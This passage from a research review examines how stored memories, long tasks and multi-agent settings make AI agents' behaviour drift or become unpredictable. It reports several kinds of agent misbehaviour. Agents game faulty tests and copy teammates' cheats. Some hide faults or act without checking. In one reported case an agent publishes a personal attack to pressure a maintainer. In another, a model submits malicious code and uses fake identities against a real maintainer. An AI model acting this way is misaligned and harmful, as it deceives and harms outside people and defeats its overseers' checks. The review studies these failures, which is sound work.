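A model's result in one column is a poor predictor of its result in another. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to act without checking, but notes hardly changed how much it cheated. Opus 4.8 was fairly careful on the first set of tasks, yet its cheating rose from 29% to 74% with notes. Fable 5 looks safe throughout the table, with cheating at 18% without notes and 19% with them. But after requests for strictness, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

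Some of the cheating figures depend on how the researchers counted unfinished runs. They stopped any run that reached 300 messages and counted it as not cheating. The published rates imply that Opus 4.8 finished about half its runs without notes and nearly four in five with them, so part of its increase comes from finishing more often. Among finished runs, notes raised its cheating rate from 60% to 95%, and Fable 5's from 22% to 34%. This comparison is also imperfect, because finished runs are not a random sample, but notes probably affected Fable 5 more than the overall figures suggest.

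The rates for hidden safeguards also come from only six notes per model, though each rate covers 600 runs. Opus 4.8 hid the fault in 8% of runs after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. One or two notes that were much more harmful than the others could easily produce such jumps. An agent in use normally has a single set of notes, so the average over six may describe its behavior poorly.

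Five of the six models belong to one family, and the researchers built the tasks to bring out the failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The tasks were fairly short, and the software automatically loaded each memory, which came from a scripted session. A working agent may have to pick the relevant note out of hundreds, which could make the problem rarer or harder to trace.

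### Personal habits in professional tools

Notes about a user's private life can also affect an agent's work. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, looked at the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool. In one of their 105 scenarios, the memory records that the user skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose a comprehensive check of the data, but the memory may lead it to choose a quick one.

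Each scenario has three versions: one with no memory, one with neutral memories about the user's private life, and one with biased memories that all suggest a trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral version shows how much any extra text changes the settings. Across eight models, 5–12% of the important settings switched from their no-memory value to a worse one with neutral memories, and 38–83% did with biased memories.

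These figures are worst cases because a language model rewrote each scenario up to four times to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. The rewriting often produced memories that shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

Drift also persisted when three commercial or open-source memory frameworks extracted the memories from conversations. The frameworks often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive, much as Liang's agents did in their notes. Biased memories shifted Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient, for example. Shifting the activity in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

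A language model can help predict which tools are at risk of drift. Dabas and colleagues had one scan 6,062 real tools for settings that involve a trade-off, such as speed against safety, and it flagged 10% of them. They then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. This test again used GPT-5.2 and scenarios refined for maximum effect, so it identifies weak points but doesn't measure how often agents will fail.

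### Lessons from bad luck

Many agents write down lessons after a failure to do better next time. If the failure was bad luck, the lesson may be wrong. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 11 recent models with 256 simulated jobs. In each job, an agent could use one of two tools, and a log of several hundred past runs showed that one was clearly more reliable. A scripted agent used the better tool, which happened to fail, and the model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

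The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note in its place. The lesson contained no evidence that wasn't already in the context. It had almost no effect when the model read it after a successful run, so the change depended on both the lesson and the reported failure.

Some switches were reasonable, because an agent could suspect a temporary fault when the log didn't show whether one failure made another more likely. The effect was 18 percentage points in that case. It was 4 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, which made switching clearly wrong.

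The models differed widely around these averages. After a failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A reader could not have predicted these differences from the content of the lessons. Opus 5.5 never chose the worse tool even though two-thirds of its lessons named it, while Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool 10.5% of the time although none of its lessons named it.

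### What remains after a reset

If an agent's behaviour has drifted, the simplest response is to restore its original instructions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original instructions were to answer carefully and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced them with instructions to be brief and decisive, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original instructions. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five difficult decisions, such as whether to release an urgent software fix.

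The score was 2.0 under the original instructions, 7.0 under the new ones and 5.4 after the reset. The share of the change that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment is small. The memories recorded what users seemed to want, and an agent with the original instructions might reasonably have followed those memories too. Tallam did not test an agent that met the same users but kept the original instructions throughout, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 68% came from the temporary change of instructions.

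The model's parameters never changed, so restoring both the original instructions and the original memory would recreate the original input and, apart from random variation, the original behaviour. Restoring only the instructions would leave the changed memory in the input. But wiping the memory also removes everything useful the agent has learned, and a developer may not know which entries to keep.

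### Out-of-date facts

A note that was accurate when the agent wrote it can also be wrong by the time the agent reads it. Suppose a team plans for 1,600 survey responses, calculates that it needs five assistants, and later cuts the plan to 1,200 responses. An agent has to notice the new number and recalculate how many assistants the team needs. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with 234 long conversations and 322 questions.

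Most systems did badly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of the questions correctly with the whole conversation in its context, and 20% with the best of the existing memory systems. GPT-5.4 Nano, the best model tested with the whole conversation, reached 28%. These were small or inexpensive models with reasoning turned off, and the researchers built each conversation around a trap, so stronger agents should do better on ordinary work. On an older benchmark that put all the necessary facts in the context, DeepSeek failed 36 of 306 questions, and judges attributed 16 of those to out-of-date or incomplete information.

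However, someone who knew what had changed, and knew that DeepSeek tended to miss changes, could have predicted many of its errors word for word. For each question, Fan and colleagues had worked out in advance what a reader who missed the update would answer. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek gave exactly that answer 64% of the time.

An outdated rule in memory can be more dangerous than an outdated fact. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an outdated policy, such as a rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release, along with its replacement. Several of these systems preserve a history by marking old entries as invalid instead of deleting them, which works only if the software checks the mark. None of the five enforced the change in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the old one first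 in every scenario. The agent saw only the policies' text, with nothing to show which was current, and took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

### Keeping a note within its limits

The most direct remedy is to change the instructions for writing notes. Nakayashiki tried two versions. In the first, the model had to judge whether the decision had been sound given what the agent knew at the time, which reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same neutral wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, which reduced the rate to 3.1%. Neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. It chose the worse tool 16.9% of the time with the original instructions, 18.4% with the first version and 15.2% with the second. The study did not test whether agents with the new instructions still learn from failures that reveal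 a real fault.

A more thorough method tests each lesson before the agent keeps it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), every lesson must state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should improve and how a program can check the result. The agent then tries the lesson on 8 cases where it ought to help, 16 where it might mislead and 16 from the agent's past successes. If the lesson helps overall but does harm in an identifiable kind of case, the software makes one revision to narrow when the lesson applies, then tests it again. In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed.

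In these tests, 3.6% of the lessons the agent kept were harmful, compared with 10.6% when the researchers left out the potentially misleading cases. Broad lessons also did more harm than specific ones, which makes Liang's finding about scope ratings look less general. But the method only works on tasks whose results a program can check. It would be hard to apply to a note about permission, because a program can't easily determine whether a user would have wanted the agent to ask.

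Other remedies apply when the agent reads its memory. Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to classify each memory as relevant or not and ignore the irrelevant ones. With this instruction, the share of settings that got worse fell from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% seen with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory from their scenarios, where private life and work never overlapped. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

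To handle out-of-date facts, Fan and colleagues had the model list every change to the relevant values and apply rules, such as preferring later values, before it answered. This raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points across six memory and search systems. Equally long but unstructured notes also helped, so part of the gain came from having the model go over the conversation again. The structure itself added 15 to 32 points. The rules closely matched the errors the benchmark was designed to provoke, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Shen and colleagues built a guard that withholds revoked entries, and it worked whenever the memory system showed which entries were marked invalid or returned policies that openly conflicted.

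Permissions have received much less attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on agents with persistent memory. Only 72 of them deal with what an agent has authority to do, and almost none offer a way to withdraw a permission or let it expire. One design, *SAFE-Mem* (2026), stores each memory entry with its source and what that source can be relied on for. If a web page says that Alice's team has approved a password manager, the agent may use the entry to tell Alice what the page said, but not to decide which password manager her team should adopt.

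Another proposal is to let memories fade. In the design that Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, each entry has a weight

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved it, and η and κ set how quickly and in what pattern the weight falls. The software archives or removes an entry once its weight is too low. Lam and colleagues offer this as a concept and report no experiment. Because t restarts with every use, an overly broad permission that the agent relied on every day would never fade, while a sensible warning about a rare danger might.

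Liang and colleagues propose that agents record who gave each permission, for which task and on what occasion, and that the software ask the user before a remembered preference leads to anything irreversible. Models could also learn to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high. They have not tested these ideas. The transcripts suggest that keeping the original context would help considerably on many tasks, but with Sonnet 4.6, even a complete record of the conversation raised the rate of unsafe actions on the coding tasks from 1% to 33%. Asking the user again does not depend on how well the agent reads its notes, but it brings back some of the interruptions the user wanted to avoid.

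## Do long autonomous tasks make behaviour harder to predict?

Even without stored notes, one early choice in a task can change all the later ones, because every action and its result go into the agent's context. A longer task also contains more choices that could go differently from one run to the next.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of completing a 20-step task. On a 100-step task, its chance falls to 13%. To have a 67% chance of completing the 100-step task, it would have to get each step right 99.6% of the time.

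The outcome gets harder to predict only up to about 34 steps, though, where success and failure are equally likely. Two runs have the same result 96% of the time on a single step, 56% on the 20-step task and 77% on the 100-step task. Agreement is higher at 100 steps than at 20 because nearly every 100-step run fails. Beyond 34 steps, a forecaster can be increasingly confident that the agent will fail, but not about where it will go wrong.

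Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, it would complete 82% of the 20-step tasks. But one mistake can lead to others, as when an agent misreads a file and bases later steps on its misreading. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes how early errors in coding tasks can take an agent further and further from the intended solution. It also points out that an agent may fail just as consistently as it succeeds.

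### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from variation between runs and how much from a consistent mistake. For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others, and let f be the model's answer in one run, written the same way. If f̄ is the average of f over many runs, then

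average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is the consistent part of the error, and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, with both summed over all questions.

A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error of 2, because its list differs from the correct one in two places. Its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time is wrong in 60% of runs, so its error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, so its variance is 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72 and its error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6.

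A model can have high error-incoherence and still give the same answer on most runs. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 10%, its error is 0.2 and its variance is 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Two of its runs agree 82% of the time, compared with 28% for the previous model. On a pass/fail test, error-incoherence is the chance that a second run would pass if the first one failed.

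*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post, argues that readers will take "incoherent" in its everyday sense, although a model that almost never errs could score close to 1 on the paper's incoherence measure. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the measure describes the makeup of errors, regardless of how many there are. Another of the researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

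The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety such as how the model would respond to being disconnected, and 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They collected at least 30 samples per question. They also varied the example questions at the start of the science and general-knowledge prompts, so those scores reflect changes in context as well as chance. The main multiple-choice results use a version of the measure based on KL divergence, but squared error gave the same pattern.

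Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, and found that error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. They call this their most robust finding. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time the researchers asked it a safety question about disconnection.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. These networks are very different from commercial agents, and the evidence on size doesn't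 support a general rule.

Averaging several runs, known as ensembling, made errors more consistent. In a test that drew 320 samples per science question from o4-mini, averaging E runs divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. In the earlier example, averaging four runs would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. Agents often can't use this method when they take actions, because they can't send four versions of an email or undo a payment to try again.

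### Longer runs or harder tasks?

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between length and inconsistent errors. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length and scored the two halves separately. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true on the coding tasks when they split runs by the number of actions.

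This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length itself causes the inconsistency. A model that starts on an unpromising approach may need more time and also be more likely to reach an unusual answer. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while longer arguments can support several. In both cases length doesn't cause the inconsistency, so cutting the run short wouldn't make the model more predictable.

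The tests of reasoning budgets support this reading. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused error-incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it.

A run's length is also a poor guide to whether the agent will fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) studied 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Across all tasks combined, failed runs were longer than successful ones, but among agents attempting the same task, those that succeeded took more steps. Agents that gathered more information before their first edit also tended to succeed more often. These results compare different agents, so they don't contradict the findings about different runs of one model.

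### Newer agents

The commercial models in *The Hot Mess of AI* were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, and several generations have followed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and combining several pieces of information. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier team had checked for errors.

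Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The chance that two runs have the same outcome is (1 + C)/2, where C is the score. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, although two of its runs agree 68% of the time. Scores based on five runs per task are also slightly too high, since an agent that succeeds half the time would get 0.2 on average instead of 0.

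Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

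The trend in consistency may look flatter than it is. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which left only rounding effects to make replies differ. Reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature, so they ran with their normal randomness. If more of the recent models were reasoning models, this could hide some of the progress. The customer service results also depend on just 26 tasks, and the researchers tried only one agent program on each benchmark.

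Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, outcome consistency typically rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. If errors simply accumulated with each step, outcomes should instead be least predictable on tasks of medium difficulty, because agents would nearly always pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones. Costs, however, became less predictable on complex tasks for most models.

Most of the agents lost little accuracy when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the data. But many did worse when the request was reworded, although the latest models handled this modestly better. Tuned models usually give the same answer to a paraphrased survey question, so the agents' sensitivity to rewording may come from the length of the tasks, which gives a small difference at the start more chances to affect the result.

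Across repeated runs, agents used similar kinds of actions but in a varying order. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a somewhat different pattern in agents that call tools with structured inputs. They mostly chose the same tools in the same order, scoring 0.87 out of 1 for consistency, but varied more in the inputs they gave those tools (0.69). Agents got 90% of tasks right where the sequence of tools was stable, compared with 61% where it wasn't, while variation in the inputs had no clear relationship with success. For developers, an unusual sequence of tools is therefore a more useful warning sign than an unusual input.

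### Does the agent know when it will fail?

Unreliable agents would be easier to use if they could identify their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched their actual success.

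An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its reports which results to check. They can do so only if its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails, a property called discrimination. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Comparing several runs of an agent can detect wrong answers better than asking the agent how confident it is. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from different documents. The agents could search, open a document or give a final answer. Mehta compared the two methods on three of the models, using half of the questions. Agreement between runs detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74, while the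 agents' stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55, about the same as guessing.

For Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, three runs agreed on 54–62% of the questions, and on those the agents were right 87–88% of the time, compared with 74–82% for single runs across all the questions. Checking for agreement hardly helped with Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy was 73% when three runs agreed and 72% for single runs. Running an agent three times triples the cost, and it is only safe if the runs can't affect anything outside the test.

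Agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time. About 61% of Claude's errors, but only 25% of Llama's, came on questions where the agent followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs. Some of these were correct answers that the automatic scoring rejected for slightly different wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Taking a majority vote among three runs, which can only correct errors that vary between runs, raised accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points for any model.

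These tasks show that an agent's errors can be mostly consistent, so *The Hot Mess of AI* is a poor basis for assuming that agents in general fail at random. But the tasks took only about five steps on average, and the same may not hold over hundreds.

### Why the same task succeeds once and fails the next time

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can often do a task, but not reliably. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. A forecaster who had seen those runs could be fairly confident about the roughly 58% of tasks that the agent solved every time or never, but would be uncertain about the other 42%.

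Randomness in choosing tokens caused only part of the variation between runs. The researchers removed it from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using software that gives the same result whatever other requests the server is handling. The share of tasks solved three times out of three rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still solved some tasks in only one or two of the three runs. The remaining differences presumably came from the computer the models were operating, such as how quickly a window opened.

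Small visual differences can make an agent less reliable. With cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs dropped from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's share fell from 45% to 42%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's didn't change.

Unclear instructions had a larger effect. The researchers rewrote the tasks to make the success criteria explicit, then gave the agents a plan based on what had worked and failed in earlier runs, which they refined once. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in all three runs.

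| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Clarified, with a refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 | 58 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 | 67 | 66 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36 | 38 | 42 |

Some of the apparent unpredictability therefore arose because the requests were vague and the scoring program accepted only some of the reasonable interpretations an agent could choose. The researchers used that program when they rewrote the tasks, so an ordinary user might not know which details to add. Making the plans also required knowing which earlier runs had succeeded. The plans helped GPT-5 most and did not help Claude, possibly because Claude often acted by using code whose effects the feedback system had trouble detecting.

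Feedback during the task helped more than clearer instructions at the start. After each failed attempt, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong and let it retry, up to five times. Kimi then solved 63% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 50% when it was told only that it had failed. Some of the gain came from the extra attempts, but the difference between the two kinds of feedback shows that the explanation also helped.

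### Firm commitment to different paths

These results are compatible with the finding that a model's branching factor usually falls as it writes. A lower branching factor makes each step easier to predict from the steps before it, but separate runs can still differ. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely plans at its first step and then follows its choice exactly for 19 more steps. The branching factor is 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so its geometric mean over all 20 steps is 2^(1/20), or about 1.04. Anyone who sees the first step can predict the rest, but two separate runs follow the same plan only half the time.

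The number of plausible complete outputs can also keep growing while the branching factor falls. If the branching factor is 1.3 for the first hundred tokens and 1.1 for the next hundred, each token in the second hundred is easier to guess, but together they still multiply the number of possible outputs by almost 14,000. Many of those outputs will lead to the same result, so their number measures variation in wording better than variation in outcomes.

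Mehta's runs fit this account. Llama's ten runs had diverged by the second step on about half the questions, and the first search largely determined what followed. Claude's and GPT-5's runs had diverged that early on only 4–6% of questions. Mehta argues that an early wrong action can commit an agent to the wrong path, and also reports that tasks with longer paths had more distinct sequences of actions.

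Yang and colleagues offer more evidence for commitment. They cut off a small reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and had the model write a new continuation, and accuracy dropped substantially. This result is hard to interpret because a new continuation sampled in the ordinary way should be right as often, on average, as the original. Some detail of the procedure probably contributed to the drop.

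They also found that models trained to reason at length gave steadier results than similar models that answered more directly. On science and maths questions, the standard deviation for single answers was 14.3 for a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model and 16.4 for an ordinary tuned model of the same size. This is compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues, who compared longer and shorter runs of the same model and measured variance only as a share of error. A reasoning model can vary less overall while variance makes up a larger share of its remaining error, as with the model above that was right 90% of the time.

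Runs of the same agent can also diverge because agents read feedback from their environment as well as their own output. Unexpected feedback raises the branching factor again, and a long task can bring a lot of it. Once two runs have opened different files or received different search results, they are working from different contexts. It should therefore be easier to predict an agent's next action while watching it work than to predict the whole run before it starts.

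### Habits across many runs

Developers may be able to forecast how an agent generally works even if they can't forecast a single run. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared 60 pairs of coding agents that solved almost the same share of tasks and ran in the same software. In 96.7% of the pairs, the two agents differed on at least three of six measures of how they worked. Two groups of runs from the same agent differed that much only 0.78% of the time. An agent's habits were therefore stable enough to distinguish it from another agent with a similar success rate.

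Some of these habits hardly depend on the task. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, an agent based on Claude 3 Opus began editing code immediately on every task, however complex, while one based on Claude Sonnet 4 waited until about the tenth step. How much a model's behaviour varies may also be stable across tasks. When Mehta ran the four models on 50 software repairs, they ranked in the same order of consistency as on the document questions. A model that works for longer is not necessarily less predictable. Claude took 53 steps on average and GPT-5 about 10, but Claude's step count varied less from run to run relative to its average (18% against 30%).

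Estimating such habits takes repeated runs on many tasks. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave an agent the same prompt and the same code ten times and found "wildly different footprints" in the number of tokens it used. The number of files it read varied even more. So a 10% difference on one task could easily be noise. Noise also affects rankings; in Mehta's data, ranking the four models from one run per question gave the wrong order 29% of the time.

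*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave the same way whenever it repeats a task and still lack a coherent strategy across tasks. Ten matching runs of one repair may therefore be little help in predicting how the agent will approach a different one, so tests of predictability should include different tasks.

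## What happens when agents act in open settings and alongside other agents?

A benchmark usually gives an agent a fixed task and ends when the agent hands in its work. In an open setting, people and other programs respond to what the agent does, and their responses become part of its next input. Anthropic's alignment blog describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A coding test would have ended when the agent submitted its code, before anyone could reject it.

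How often an agent misbehaves depends on two things:

rate of misbehaviour = Σ P(x) · P(misbehaviour | x)

The probability that an agent behaves a certain way depends on how likely it is to face each possible situation and how likely it is to behave that way in each one. Tests estimate how likely the behavior is in situations that the testers choose. In an open setting, the situations the agent faces depend partly on its own actions and on how others react. A forecaster who knew exactly how the agent would act in every situation would still have to predict which situations it would face.

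### A cheat in the shared record

When AI agents work alongside each other, one agent's action can change the inputs of all the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with six commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, where a correct solution fails a faulty test. Their instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. In the team versions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

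Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Not all Claude models resisted copying, however. Hu and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a different setting.

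The study's total of about 20,000 agents includes each agent once for every round it worked. Four-fifths of that total were GPT-5.6 Luna, so the detailed results on how cheating spreads are mainly about that one model.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration. A rejection removes the permission, but the record still contains code that passes the faulty test.

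Permission in the prompt can be enough to make agents cheat. When the prompt included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, only four of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The sentence also explains why 33% of agents in the first team experiment cheated before seeing any teammate's work, so part of the apparent effect of teamwork came from the prompt.

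### From one agent to a team

Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and all of them then read the record. The chance that the record contains at least one cheat is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If agents cheat 94% of the time when they see an accepted cheat and 4% of the time when they don't, the average rate in the second round is 66%, compared with the 7% we would have predicted from testing agents alone. In a team of four, the same agents would average 27%.

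Few teams would fall near these averages, because within any one team either nearly every agent cheats or nearly none does. GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour is easy to predict once an accepted cheat is in the record, but it is hard to predict whether a first cheat will appear and pass the check. Vaid recommends that developers test models with other agents' graded work in view. Such tests would reveal the 94% rate but not how often real teams produce a first cheat. Most of the experiments don't measure that either, because Vaid planted the first cheat.

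Timing also changes the result. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the software had already accepted it. Seeing an accepted cheat can also affect later tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen one earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

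Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

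Copying the planted cheater can't explain all of this. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid hadn't planted, and at most six of them could see the planted cheater's code. Most of the initial 11% must have cheated for another reason, perhaps because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates try honestly and fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. The comparison between 44% and 2% is also less controlled than the experiments on labels, because Vaid set only the first cheater's position.

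Other networks worked on a different problem. Each also had a planted cheater, but no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions. Someone who saw cheating spread on the first problem and expected the same on the second would have been wrong.

### An unexpected attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a more serious failure in July 2026, while measuring how well models could break into computer systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities, and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It expected them to attack only the simulated network. It didn't tell them to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment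 training.

Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

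In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough.

### What the replays changed

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI then investigated what would have stopped Mythos 5. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's earlier work with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the situation.

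After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but its actions did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The question and the task used the same summary, so missing information can't explain the gap between the model's judgement and its actions. Five other models also often continued an attack that they said would harm real people, though Claude Opus 5.5 did not. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. They also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every case they counted was a completed attack.

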